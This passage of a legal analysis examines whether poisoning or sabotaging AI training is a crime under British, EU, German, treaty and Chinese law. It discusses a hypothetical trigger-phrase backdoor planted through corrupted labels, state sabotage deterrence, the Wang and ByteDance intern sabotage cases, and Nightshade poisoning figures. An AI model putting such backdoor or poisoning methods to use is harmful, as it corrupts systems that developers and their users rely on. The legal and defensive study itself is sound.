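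The case is less certain for the weights. They are data in a computer and people rely on them, but the same difficulty arises as in American law, because a newly trained model may never have worked without its backdoor. The prosecutor's case is stronger if the developer was continuing training from a checkpoint, because the poison then makes an existing, dependable set of weights worse.

A British prosecutor can largely avoid this problem. Section 3 requires intention or recklessness as to impairment, but not actual impairment, so it may be enough that the poisoner meant some future program to fail when the trigger appeared. A defendant could still reply that a program cannot be "impaired" by a fault it has had from the start. No British court appears to have decided the point for a trained model.

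### What European Union law requires

The European Union's *Directive 2013/40/EU* (2013) sets minimum rules that every member state except Denmark had to put into its own criminal law by September 2015. National legislatures may go further, so an act the Directive doesn't cover may still be a crime in a particular country.

Article 4 requires states to punish anyone who seriously hinders or interrupts the functioning of an information system by inputting, transmitting, damaging, deleting, altering or suppressing data. Article 5 requires them to punish anyone who deletes, damages, alters or suppresses data on a system or makes it inaccessible, whether or not this affects how the system functions. Article 5 easily covers an intruder who rewrites stored labels or deletes a checkpoint. It may not cover someone who only adds new examples, because it does not mention inputting or transmitting data,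 and adding examples may not count as altering data.

Both articles apply to acts committed intentionally and "without right", meaning without authorisation from the owner or another right holder of the system, or in breach of national law. Recklessness is not enough, so the researcher with the untested patch would fall outside the European minimum. The preamble also protects people who did not know they lacked permission, and testers whom a company has hired to probe its security. Under the preamble, a breach of terms of service or of an employer's rules about private use should not, on its own, make access a crime. Tampering by employees still falls within the two articles, and national courts should take account of access that came with the offender's job.

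States may leave minor cases unpunished. The European Union's example of a minor case is one where the damage, or the risk to the integrity of a system or data, is insignificant. In training, the number of records affected is a poor guide to harm, because a few can be enough to plant a backdoor. A court that counted only the records would dismiss some of the most harmful cases as trivial.

National law must set a maximum sentence of at least two years for cases that are not minor, and at least five if the offence causes serious damage, is committed by a criminal organisation or hits critical infrastructure. Major financial cost can count as serious damage. States must also punish attempted offences under both articles, as American law does.

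### The German version

In the English translation published by juris, a legal information company, the German Criminal Code covers interference with data and data processing in two sections. Section 303a punishes anyone who unlawfully deletes, suppresses or alters data, or makes it unusable, with up to two years in prison. Section 303b, on computer sabotage, punishes interference with data processing "of substantial importance to another". The maximum sentence is three years, or five if the processing is of substantial importance to a business or public authority. It rises to ten in especially serious cases, such as those involving major financial loss.

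Interference under section 303b can consist of an offence under section 303a, damage to equipment, or entering or transmitting data with the intention of harming another person. The German government added this last form in a 2006 bill because people can abuse data entry, which is neutral in itself, to cause serious disruption, for example by flooding a server with requests. The intention to harm separates that abuse from ordinary network activity. Harm includes any disadvantage, financial or otherwise, and knowing that it will necessarily follow is enough to establish intention.

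The German text also requires the disruption to be considerable, a word that the English translation leaves out. According to the bill, this means a more than insignificant impairment of the smooth running of the processing. The bill also describes the interest that the section protects as the proper functioning of data processing. These two descriptions can lead to different conclusions about a poisoned training run, because the run may go smoothly and still produce something its owner would never have accepted.

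An older problem with section 303a is deciding who has the right to dispose of particular data. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, commented in the same Bundestag document that almost all legal scholars criticised the section. It said that this right was extremely hard to determine in networked systems, and it feared that the section would not survive constitutional review. Training data makes the question harder still, because a single dataset may contain a photographer's image, a contractor's label and a publisher's selection, stored on a computing centre's disks for a developer.

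In most cases German prosecutors also need a request from the victim, unless they see a special public interest in acting without one. Especially serious cases of computer sabotage do not need a request. In other cases, a developer that wants to keep a sabotaged run quiet can often prevent a trial by not making one.

### The two cybercrime treaties

The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, is the model for much of this European law. About eighty states have joined it, including the United States and Britain, but Russia and China have not. Article 4 on data interference and Article 5 on system interference closely resemble the Directive's two offences, except that the Convention lets a state limit data interference to acts causing serious harm.

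The treaty's explanatory report defines its verbs. "Alteration" means changing existing data. Putting in malicious code, such as a virus, counts as data interference, and so does the change the code makes. For system interference, the report treats hindering as serious if data is sent in such a form, size or frequency that it significantly reduces the owner's ability to use the system. The offender must intend to cause that serious hindrance.

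The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime has almost the same pair of offences in Articles 9 and 10. The General Assembly adopted the treaty on 24 December 2024, and it will enter into force after forty states have become parties, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026), a newspaper column from early November, counted 95 signatories and three ratifications. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam. Azerbaijan has limited the data interference offence to cases of serious harm.

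China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed the treaty on the first day. Germany, Canada and India followed during 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Its list of changes up to late September shows no American signature. After the opening ceremony, the US State Department told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that it was still reviewing the treaty.

Some governments already want to add offences. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe a Chinese proposal to punish people who deliberately spread false information using AI, and a Russian draft that covers the criminal use of AI. The Russian draft would also preserve offences for any other intentional unlawful act committed through computer systems that causes substantial harm. This broad provision might cover a poisoned training run,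 but the AI offences they describe concern people who misuse AI, not people who interfere with its training.

### A supplier delivers corrupted labels

Suppose a company sells a developer 100,000 example conversations under a contract that describes the labels as accurate. The company has changed 300 of them on its director's instructions. Each changed example contains an odd phrase followed by an answer that complies with a dangerous request, so that the phrase will act as a trigger. The file matches its hash because the company computed the hash after making the changes. Training runs normally and the finished model passes ordinary tests, but it has a backdoor.

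| Provision | Can supplying new data be enough? | What else must the prosecutor prove? | Likely answer for the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Act, section 3 | Yes, if it is a knowingly unauthorised act | Intention to impair, or recklessness | Probably guilty |
| System interference (Directive Article 4, Budapest Article 5, UN Article 10) | Yes | Intentional and serious hindering of a system | Doubtful while the system works |
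| Data interference (Directive Article 5, Budapest Article 4, UN Article 9) | Generally no | A change to data, made without right | Probably not guilty |
| German section 303a | No | Unlawful change to data | Probably not guilty |
| German section 303b | Yes, with intention to harm another | Considerable disruption of important processing | Unsettled |

The case is strongest under British law. Parliament provided that doing an act includes causing it to be done, so it does not matter that the developer's own staff loaded the file. The supplier will argue that the staff consented to loading it. The High Court rejected a similar defence in *DPP v Lennon* in 2006, after a teenager had sent his former employer millions of emails. The judges held that a computer's owner normally consents to receiving email, but not to messages sent to disrupt the system. By the same reasoning, a developer who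 agrees to receive accurate labels has not agreed to a concealed trigger. However, Lennon's emails were meant to overwhelm a machine, and a court might treat a deceptive delivery as a matter for fraud law instead.

A contractor who prepared the false labels for the supplier could face a separate British charge. It is an offence to make or supply an article intending it to be used to commit a section 3 offence, and an "article" includes electronic data. The matching offence in the Directive covers only computer programs and passwords, so it does not cover a file of conversations.

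The data-interference articles fit badly because the supplier changed the labels while they were still its own, on its own computers, and never touched anything the developer had stored. The prosecutor could argue that the poison altered the developer's weights, but the developer wanted training to alter the weights, and its own software did so. The comparison with a virus in the Council of Europe's report helps the prosecutor a little, since a poisoned example also makes somebody else's computer produce a harmful result. But a labelled conversation is only data for a calculation, whereas a virus contains instructions that run.

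System interference covers inputting data, but the backdoor is designed to leave the system working. The better the supplier hides it, the harder it is to prove a serious hindrance or an intention to cause one. The prosecutor's best argument relies on the Directive's definition of an information system, which includes the data the system stores and processes for its operation and use. If the weights count as part of the system, a model that drops its safeguards on command is not functioning properly. German prosecutors would face the same argument over whether the test is smooth running or proper functioning.

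If the supplier instead sends labels so bad that training keeps failing, the developer loses the use of its machines, and both Article 4 and section 303b fit much better. Continental law therefore applies most clearly to crude sabotage, which the developer will probably notice anyway, and least clearly to a hidden backdoor.

The supplier may still have committed ordinary fraud by lying about what it sold. The Budapest Convention's offence of computer-related fraud fits less well, because it requires manipulation of data processing that directly causes a loss of property, and an intention to make a dishonest economic gain. A competitor's agent who gives the dataset away to ruin a model may cause a large loss without any transfer of property.

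If a prosecutor proves an offence under the Directive, the supplier can be punished as well as the director. States must make a company liable when someone in a leading position commits the offence for the company's benefit, or when poor supervision lets an employee do so. Sanctions must include fines, and may include a ban on trading or the closure of the business. The EU AI Act requires some developers to protect their systems against poisoning, but it does not make poisoning an offence.

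### When the saboteur is a state

All these laws are aimed at individuals and companies. The two treaties oblige governments to punish people who interfere with computers, but do not clearly forbid governments from interfering with one another's computers. According to the Council of Europe's report, the words "without right" exclude conduct under lawful government authority, including action to protect national security. The European Union's definition of the legal persons that members must be able to punish excludes states and public bodies exercising state authority. British law similarly exempts acts that another statute authorises.

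An officer who sabotages a foreign training run on orders may therefore commit a crime in the country where the machines are but not at home. The victim's courts are unlikely to be able to try the officer. The United States has charged Chinese and Russian military officers with breaking into computers, but their governments do not hand them over.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data-labelling company Scale AI, argues that the threat of such sabotage could keep the peace as states pursue superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A state that got it first might dominate the others, and a state that lost control of it might endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore have strong reasons to stop any one state from racing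 ahead, and each government, knowing this, would hesitate to race. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the leading powers.

A state begins by spying on a rival's AI projects and may then covertly degrade its training runs. If that fails, it can openly launch cyberattacks on power plants or cooling systems, and finally strike the data centres physically. To reduce the danger, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that governments explain these steps to each other in advance, build data centres away from cities and allow more inspection, so that nobody attacks a harmless project by mistake.

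Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises the serious objection that nobody may be able to tell when to act. Satellites can find a large data centre but not a better algorithm, so a rival may be much closer to a breakthrough than its buildings suggest. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics later that year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that deterrence can work without perfect information or an exact red line, as nuclear deterrence has, and that the alternatives are worse. Large projects also need thousands of people and huge quantities of chips and electricity, which gives spies many ways to learn about them.

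The word "assured" is harder to defend. After a ruined training run, a developer can go back to a checkpoint, fix the fault and start again, whereas a country cannot restore its cities after a nuclear attack. Sabotage might have to continue for years, against a rival that learns from each attack and spreads its work over more sites. A defender of the scheme can answer that repeated delay is enough to discourage a race. Yet a government that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its project and finish quickly, which would make the warning signs even harder to read.

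If a government was expecting an attack, it could also mistake innocent failures like those in the Apertus 1.5 project for one, and might retaliate against a country that had done nothing.

### What international law says about such sabotage

The rules that bind states here come mainly from customary international law and the UN Charter. The most obvious is sovereignty, since a data centre stands on some state's territory even if a private company owns it. Governments disagree about how this rule applies online. France has said that a cyber operation by another state can breach its sovereignty if it produces effects on French territory, so on its view quietly corrupting a training run there would probably be unlawful. Germany accepts the rule but excludes negligible effects, so the result would depend on how much harm the corruption did. The British government has held since 2018 that no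 separate rule of this kind exists for cyber operations, so on its view the same act could be lawful unless it broke some other rule.

The principle of non-intervention has wider support, but fewer acts breach it. The International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that a prohibited intervention uses coercion on matters that a state may decide freely, such as its economic system and foreign policy. Whether to develop advanced AI looks like such a matter. An open threat to wreck every run until a government changes its policy is coercive. A secret change to a dataset, with no demand attached, is less clearly coercive, because the victim does not know it is under pressure. Some governments and lawyers would still call it coercive if it takes away the state's control over its own policy.

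The UN Charter forbids both the use of force and the threat of it. Bombing a data centre is plainly force, and a cyberattack that made a power station explode would probably be treated the same way, but altering a few training labels would not be. The ban on threats is a problem for deterrence as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe it, because the more severe steps work only if a state threatens them in advance. Such a threat would be lawful only if carrying it out would be lawful.

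A state might claim self-defence, but the UN Charter allows this in response to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. Countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts in response to another state's breach, require an earlier breach, and no general rule currently forbids a state to train a powerful model. Necessity requires a grave and imminent danger and no other way of meeting it. A government that sabotaged a rival because the rival might build superintelligence in a few years would have trouble showing either. If a treaty limited training, breaking it would be a wrongful act to which other parties could respond with countermeasures, though still without using force.

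## Two Chinese court cases on sabotage by insiders

American and British courts do not seem to have ruled on interference with AI training, but courts in Beijing have dealt with it at least twice, in cases against insiders. In one, an engineer went to prison for deleting a company's models and training data. In the other, ByteDance won damages from a former intern who had interfered with its training jobs, though far less than it had asked for.

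### What Article 286 forbids

Article 286 of China's Criminal Law makes it an offence to destroy a computer information system. Despite the name, the system does not have to be beyond repair. The article covers three kinds of act when they break state regulations:

- deleting, changing, adding to or interfering with a system's functions, so that it cannot operate normally;
- deleting, changing or adding to the data or application programs in a system;
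- deliberately making or spreading viruses and other destructive programs that affect a system's normal operation.

"State regulations" means national laws and the central government's rules, so breaking an employer's rules is not enough on its own. This requirement is rarely an obstacle, because China's Cybersecurity Law forbids interfering with the normal functioning of other people's networks.

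The act must also have serious consequences. The sentence is then up to five years in prison or a short period of detention, and normally five to fifteen years in prison if the consequences are especially serious. The Supreme People's Court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate, which heads the prosecution service, set the thresholds in a 2011 interpretation. A loss of 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) counts as serious, and a loss of 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) as especially serious. Loss includes the necessary cost of restoring data and functions. Prosecutors can also rely on the number of systems affected, as in the United States.

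Article 286 requires intent, not just negligence, so an engineer who deletes a dataset by mistake commits no offence under it. However, Chinese law treats people as acting intentionally if they know that their act will cause harm and let it happen. This is closer to the British approach to recklessness than to the American rule for insiders.

Some Chinese scholars think prosecutors use the offence too widely. In *破坏计算机信息系统罪罪量要素的界定*, an article on the offence's harm thresholds, 于 and 宋 (2023) argue that it tends to become a catch-all for wrongs that belong under other offences. They would require a court to find harm to the system's normal operation before considering how large the harm was, and to find that the offender knew the basic facts that made the harm serious. They would also read "direct economic loss" strictly, but give more weight to how long the disruption lasted.

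Their point about normal operation matters for poisoned training data. The clause on data does not mention normal operation, and it covers adding data as well as changing it, so its wording goes further than the European Union's offence of data interference. But in a guiding case of 2020, which Chinese courts are supposed to follow in similar cases, the Supreme People's Court took a narrower view. Hackers had added links to other people's websites, and the court held that this was not destruction of a system unless it substantially damaged the system's functions or stopped it from operating normally. A backdoor that leaves everything else working might fall outside the offence for the same reason.

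An earlier guiding case, from 2018, helps the prosecution. Staff in Xi'an stuffed cotton yarn into the intake of an air-quality monitor, which made its readings too low. The computer worked as designed, but the court still convicted them because the data was seriously distorted. A prosecutor could compare this to feeding false examples to a training run. A defendant would reply that a monitor exists to give accurate readings, whereas a training system is supposed to fit whatever data it receives. No Chinese court appears to have decided this question.

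### The engineer who deleted 89 terabytes

The case of an engineer surnamed Wang raised none of these difficulties, because he deleted the data outright. The Supreme People's Procuratorate publicised the case on its WeChat account on 4 August 2026, according to *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026), a report in the business newspaper 每日经济新闻. The fullest account is *员工为干私活腾空间用代码17小时删光公司89TB数据，被判赔20.4万元* (2026), which the Chongqing news site 华龙网 reprinted from the Procuratorate Daily. That newspaper belongs to the prosecution service, so the public knows Wang's defence mainly through the prosecutors' description of it.

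Wang joined a technology company in Beijing's Dongcheng district in January 2024 and worked as an algorithm engineer in a department that made short dramas with AI. The department kept its files on a group of servers called cluster A, which it shared with the company's AI games department. Between 23 July and 5 August, managers posted three notices in the department's chat group. They told everyone to move their work and personal files to a new cluster, after which the department would lose its permission to use cluster A. Everyone in the department, including Wang, replied that they had received the notices.

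At about four in the afternoon on 3 September, Wang logged in to cluster A with his old account, which still worked. He looked for his own department's folder but could not find it. He then opened the games department's folder and tried to list its contents, but gave up when the system was slow to respond. He used full administrator rights to run a command that deleted everything in the folder without asking for confirmation, and went home.

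The command ran for more than 17 hours before the company's technicians traced it to Wang's computer and stopped it. By then it had deleted 89 terabytes, roughly seventy times the size of a full checkpoint of the larger Apertus model. The folder held all the games department's development files, including several models for turning text into three-dimensional objects and the data used to train them. The company dismissed Wang the next day. The games department stopped its other work and spent nearly 20 days recovering most of the data.

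The company went to the police on 22 October 2024, and officers arrested Wang on 27 November. Prosecutors charged him under Article 286 in June 2025. On 4 March 2026 the court accepted all their allegations, sentenced him to five years and ten months, and ordered him to pay the company about 204,000 yuan (about $28,000). The appeal court upheld the judgment on 26 June.

### Whether the deletion was a mistake

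Some news reports mention a mistaken deletion because that was Wang's defence. He said that after the notices he thought the company had abandoned cluster A, and that he didn't know another department's data was still there.

Prosecutors checked this against the messages on his phone. Wang had agreed to train models for a man named Gao, using his employer's data and computing power. In one message he told Gao about someone who had lost a job for using company resources the same way, and then offered to run Gao's work on the company's machines. They were still discussing changes to a model on the morning of the deletion. About a month later, Wang told Gao that he didn't know whether his next job would offer as much computing power, and that he would dare to do it again.

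The prosecutors concluded from this and other evidence that Wang had deleted the files to make room for a model he wanted to download for Gao. The messages prove that Wang was doing private work and show that he knew it was forbidden. In their account, the prosecutors quote no message in which he discusses the deletion or says he knew the games department still needed its files. But the messages make his story less believable, since someone clearing space on a cluster presumably expects it to keep running.

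His conduct that afternoon may be stronger evidence than the messages. He had failed to find his own department's folder, so he had reason to know that the one he opened belonged to somebody else. He then deleted it without seeing what it contained. Even if he hoped the files were useless, a court could find that he knew they might not be and deleted them anyway.

The finding about permission is simpler, because Wang's department had told him that its right to use cluster A was ending, and he had acknowledged the notice. An American court applying *Van Buren* to the same facts would have to decide whether a notice ends a user's authorised access while his password still works, but Article 286 has no separate test of access. The company could easily have avoided this question by closing the old accounts. In December 2025 the prosecutors formally advised it to improve its controls, backups,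 emergency response and staff training in ethics and law.

Press summaries sometimes exaggerate the damage. 北京新闻广播's *程序员为干私活，恶意删除公司海量AI核心数据，被判五年十个月* (2026), a Beijing radio report, says that all the company's AI research stopped, whereas the prosecutors say that the games department's projects stopped. Both describe the deletion as deliberate.

### Why a training system counted as a computer information system

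The prosecutors also had to show that Wang had destroyed a "computer information system". A government regulation defines this as a system of people and machines that collects, processes, stores, transmits or retrieves information for a particular purpose. The 2011 interpretation describes it more simply, as a system that can process data automatically.

The prosecutors argued that the model itself met this test because it combined hardware, software and data, and researchers interacted with it through commands and a development platform. They added that it could learn from data and develop abilities beyond its written code. An outside specialist they brought in as a technical adviser argued more narrowly that the training system was already complete and could process data automatically over long periods, even though the company had not yet put the models on the market. Deleting the training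 data stopped that system from working normally.

The specialist's version is easier to defend, because a cluster that runs training jobs clearly processes data automatically, whether or not a file of weights does. This version also avoids the question of whether a model that nobody has used can be "operating normally". The prosecutors may not have needed to classify the model at all, since Article 286 covers deleting the data that a system stores. 每日经济新闻 welcomed the case as the first to mark out criminal protection for an AI company's core assets, but a court could have convicted someone on much the same grounds for deleting an ordinary company's sales records.

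The prosecutors also argued for counting computing power as part of the loss. An accounting firm put staff wages at over 160,000 yuan and the computing power spent on restoring data and related work at over 40,000 yuan. The prosecutors said the cluster's processors had gone from full load to idle, but the audited items they describe do not include the value of the lost research time.

Counting computing power did not affect Wang's sentencing range, because the wages alone were more than three times the 50,000 yuan threshold for especially serious consequences. The computing cost alone would not have reached it. A defence lawyer might object that the company would have paid its staff anyway, but the prosecutors reasoned that the company had to use this labour to undo the harm.

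Wang's sentence is close to the five-year minimum but severe by American standards. Michael Thomas spent four months in custody for deletions that cost his employer more than four times as much as Wang's did. The difference in sentences comes largely from the Chinese minimum, which gives judges little discretion once the loss passes 50,000 yuan.

### ByteDance and its former intern

Tian Keyu, a postgraduate student at Peking University, worked as an intern in ByteDance's commercial technology team from 2021. The company dismissed him in August 2024. Rumours then spread that he had sabotaged a training run on 8,000 processors and cost the company millions of dollars, but ByteDance called the rumours "seriously exaggerated", according to Reuters' *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says*.

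ByteDance sued him that November in the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing, asking for 8 million yuan in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. According to the technology news site TechNode, ByteDance said Tian had tampered with code in a research project and had repeatedly denied it.

The dispute returned to the news in October 2026, when Tian, who had just raised nearly $30 million for an AI start-up, gave his own account on a podcast. Former colleagues responded with a written statement that drew on internal records and code. *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, compares both accounts with ByteDance's notices from 2024. The accounts differ on nearly every important point.

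| | Tian | ByteDance in 2024 | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | About five times in roughly ten days | June and July 2024 | March to late July 2024 |
| Motive | To stop an intern who was shutting down other people's jobs | Unhappy with how the team shared its resources | Suggest competition for processors |
| What he did | Stopped or froze a colleague's program, using code that a chatbot wrote | Wrote and tampered with code | Changed shared training code, data handling and a ready-made model's weights, and killed parts of jobs |
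| Who was affected | One intern | A research project, but no official projects or business operations | Two projects, one of them a large team effort |

Tian says that a new intern had been taking other people's share of the processors and ending their jobs. He says that colleagues complained to their manager without result, so he began to stop that intern's jobs in return. He accepts that this was wrong, immature and impulsive. He denies planting a virus, wanting more processors for himself, or touching anyone else's work. He also says that he never denied what he did, which contradicts ByteDance's account.

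The colleagues' statement describes much more elaborate interference, beginning in March 2024 with LlamaGen, an image-generation project that interns ran on fewer than 100 processors. The colleagues allege that Tian altered the weights of a model that LlamaGen used to interpret text. The trouble stopped when the team downloaded a fresh copy of the model, but nobody found the cause at the time.

The statement says that between May and July the target changed to Goku, a video-generation project that was receiving more and more of the company's processors. It alleges changes to the parts of the training software that choose random numbers, load data and adjust the weights, and a hidden way to regain access to machines through saved checkpoints. It says the changes looked like random software faults or hardware failures.

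At first, Goku's training broke down every day or two. Later it could hardly run for two or three hours, and the error measure jumped so often that the experiments were useless. According to the statement, teams in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the runs around the clock and met every morning and evening. If even part of this is true, the teams lost far more working time than five stopped jobs would explain.

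The statement is signed, though different versions list different numbers of people. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), a report by the technology desk of the news site Phoenix, examined the online profiles of three named witnesses. It found that they had worked as interns at ByteDance and that two were joint first authors of the Goku paper. They were therefore probably there, but this does not confirm what they say about Tian. They are also the people whose work suffered, and no court is known to have accepted their allegations. ByteDance's notices describe tampering with code, which is more than Tian admits, but over two months instead of the four or five alleged in the statement.

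### How the team found the altered code

According to the colleagues, they found the changes partly by luck. On 30 July 2024, someone investigating another failure noticed strange code in the data-loading part of the training software on one machine. The team checked the machine's login records and found that only its owner and Tian had logged in. When the team leader asked Tian why, he said he had wanted to study the code. Nobody had more direct evidence, so the team did not pursue the matter further that day.

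On 31 July another colleague found a large amount of code in Tian's personal directory that seemed designed to disrupt training. Everyone working on the failures stopped what they were doing to compare these files with the faults of the previous months. ByteDance's security staff then formally questioned Tian, and the company dismissed him the next month.

The statement says that Tian was in the team's troubleshooting chat throughout and attended its meetings, so he knew which explanations his colleagues were testing. It alleges that he adjusted his changes so that their tests would miss them. The team had opened the investigation to everyone concerned because it did not suspect a colleague. In his podcast account, Tian does not address what he did during the investigation or the files in his directory.

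Login records show who entered a machine, but not what they did there. The files in Tian's directory are stronger evidence, especially if they match the altered code line by line. Matching the files to earlier failures is less reliable, because large training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, as the Apertus team's did. A court measuring the damage would need to separate the failures Tian caused from those that would have happened anyway. The affected team could not do this at the time, and by late July the evidence was months old.

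### What the civil court awarded

The first-instance court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan (about $69,000) for breach of contract. It rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan in tort (the law of compensation for wrongful harm) and its request for an apology. 凤凰网科技 reported on 13 October 2026 that ByteDance had appealed. The case was still pending on 16 October, when 字母榜 noted that the original judgment was not public. There appears to be no later report of a ruling on the appeal.

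Accounts differ on whether Tian must give up his wages in addition to paying the 500,000 yuan. 凤凰网科技 says the court also confiscated all his internship pay. 聯合新聞網's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元*, a Taiwanese report that draws on Bloomberg, mentions both. But Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals three years of intern wages plus some of the company's legal costs.

Tian's version is plausible. If the legal costs were the 20,000 yuan that ByteDance claimed, the rest comes to about 13,000 yuan a month over three years, a believable wage for an intern at a large technology company. Reporters may therefore have counted one sum twice. But the court could also have used his wages to calculate the damages and then ordered him to repay the wages as well. Only the judgment would show which happened.

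### Why one case led to prison and the other to damages

The wording of Article 286 does not explain the difference. Stopping somebody else's training jobs interferes with a system's functions, and a few lost runs on expensive machines could cost more than 10,000 yuan. If a court accepted the former colleagues' account, the wages for weeks of troubleshooting in three cities would probably exceed the 50,000 yuan threshold too.

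The more immediate reason is that the two companies took different routes. Wang's employer went to the police, and the state investigated and prosecuted him. ByteDance dismissed Tian, reported him to his university and sued him, but there is no public sign that the police or prosecutors opened a case against him. TechNode wrote in 2024 that ByteDance might pursue criminal charges if the evidence supported them, and the company does sometimes refer employees to the authorities. According to IT之家's *字节跳动通报 2026 年二季度内部违规案例* (2026), it dismissed 114 employees for breaking its rules in the second quarter of 2026, referred eight of them as criminal suspects and sued six. It has not publicly explained its choice in Tian's case.

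The evidence also differed. Wang's company had evidence of a single command, entered one afternoon from an identifiable computer. Wang didn't deny entering it, so the dispute was about what he knew, and the authorities had his phone. ByteDance had months of failures, some of which may not have been sabotage, and the defendant admitted causing only a few of them. A company suing in a civil court also cannot search an opponent's phone as the police can.

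ByteDance had also weakened its own case in public. In October 2024, to reassure people that its commercial models were safe, it said that the intern had affected no official projects and that the rumoured losses were exaggerated, but it then asked for 8 million yuan. Legal experts cited by TechNode thought that wasted computing power could justify a claim of that size, but a judge would still want to see which computing power was wasted and why.

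When a breach of contract also damages somebody's property, China's Civil Code lets the victim choose between a contract claim and a tort claim. The court may therefore have rejected the tort claim because the contract already covered the same harm, or because ByteDance could not prove the size of its loss. Tian says that the judges set the award at their discretion, which suggests that they had no precise figure for the loss. Rejecting the tort claim does not necessarily mean that they believed his version of events.

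Tian owes more than twice as much as Wang, although Wang went to prison and Tian stayed free. Wang owes about 204,000 yuan, most of it for the work of restoring files that his company largely recovered.

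## Deciding whether misleading content placed in public is interference

Wang and Tian both worked inside their employers' systems. Someone without such access can still affect a model by publishing misleading material on their own website and waiting for a crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically, to pick it up. The developer's own software then carries the material into the training data, without the publisher ever accessing the developer's machines. No court appears to have decided whether this is a crime.

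Whether misleading content placed in public counts as interference probably depends on who publishes it and why. Artists do so to protect their pictures, protesters to hurt the AI industry, and advertisers to get their products recommended. An attacker could also buy abandoned web addresses that a public dataset still links to and put misleading content there. In each case a court would ask who caused the material to reach the developer, whether the publisher needed anyone's permission, what the publisher intended, and whom the material harmed.

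### Artists who alter their own images

Nightshade is a free program from the University of Chicago that artists run on their pictures before posting them. It can change the pixels in a picture of a dog so slightly that a person still sees a dog, while an image generator that trains on the picture picks up the features of, say, a cat. If enough pictures captioned "dog" are altered this way, the model starts drawing cats when users ask for dogs.

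Poisoning an image generator can take few images. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) found that, in a dataset of 600 million captioned images, more than 92% of concepts each appeared with under 0.04% of the images. A poisoner therefore has to outweigh only the unpoisoned images of one concept. Fifty Nightshade images were usually enough to make the image generator Stable Diffusion XL draw a cow when asked for a car, whereas crudely mislabelled images took 500 to 1,000. The damage also spread to related concepts, so poisoning "fantasy art" affected images of dragons. Poisoning 250 concepts with 100 images each made the model perform worse than a system from 2017.

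The same team makes Glaze, which stops people from copying an artist's style by fine-tuning a model on ten or twenty of the artist's pictures. A court would find Glaze much easier to accept as self-protection than Nightshade, because Glaze spoils only the fine-tuned copy, while Nightshade aims to corrupt the underlying model for everyone who uses it. Artists had downloaded the two tools almost nine million times by June 2025, according to the University of Cambridge.

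Shan and colleagues present Nightshade as a deterrent. Artists can ask developers not to train on their work, but compliance is voluntary and there is no reliable way to check it. Poisoning the pictures gives developers a reason to respect the request. They also describe how companies might cooperate, with Disney poisoning images of "Cinderella" while others poison images of "Mermaid".

An artist can alter and post their own picture without anyone's permission, and the developer's crawler fetches it. The artist mainly wants to be left alone, but knows that a developer who takes the picture anyway may end up with a worse model. A worse model would also harm the developer's customers, who had no part in the dispute.

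### Whether publishing can be a computer crime

The most likely American charge is intentional damage by transmitting information or code. Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018), in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, thought poisoning "could plausibly" fit. Their example was an attack on a healthcare dataset that changed a tenth of patients' doses by 359%, and they suggested prosecutors could treat the poisoned examples as the code. They were less sure about systems with an open-ended purpose, because it is hard to say when an innocent input becomes a malicious one.

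A blog post by the software company HubSpot applies the same offence to Nightshade. An artist who uses Nightshade can hardly deny knowing that developers might collect the picture, since the program is meant to deter them from doing so, and no developer has agreed to the damage.

The crawler's request for the picture is not a complete defence, because victims' browsers also request the web pages where criminals plant malicious code. But a malicious page attacks the visitor's computer as soon as it loads, whereas an altered picture does nothing until the developer decides to train on it.

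An artist's lawyer would first point out that the developer took the picture uninvited. American courts have generally let companies collect data from public websites, as in the *hiQ* case, but those decisions do not oblige websites to supply data that is good for training. Publishers have also long planted false entries to catch copyists. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a telephone company had put fictitious listings in its directory, and a rival reproduced four of them. The Supreme Court did not suggest that the company had wronged the rival. However, the company only wanted to detect copying, while Nightshade is meant to make copying costly. HubSpot also asks whether outlawing Nightshade would oblige artists to keep their work readable to AI models, which the law does not now require.

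Intent is another obstacle for the prosecution. A person who is practically certain of a result may intend it in law, but knowing that the result is possible is not enough. Twenty altered pictures on a personal website may never reach a training run, and may be too few to matter if they do. A large group that agrees to poison the same concept can expect more success, so the cooperation that Shan and colleagues recommend makes the tool more effective and its users easier to prosecute.

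The publisher can also argue that publication is speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to treat false statements as generally outside the First Amendment's protection of speech. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that a publisher was not liable to readers who fell seriously ill after relying on its mushroom guide. Those readers had bought the book, whereas a developer training on public content may have paid the publisher nothing. Even Kilovaty, who thinks some manipulation of AI is already a crime, accepts that some of it may be protected speech.

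This argument is weaker when people can't see the message. In a Nightshade picture, the part that misleads the model is invisible to viewers, so a court could treat it as a tool instead of expression. An appeals court took a similar approach in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), accepting that computer code is speech but allowing the government to restrict what the code does. The result would be a little perverse, because a false article that can mislead thousands of readers would get more protection than pixels that mislead only a model.

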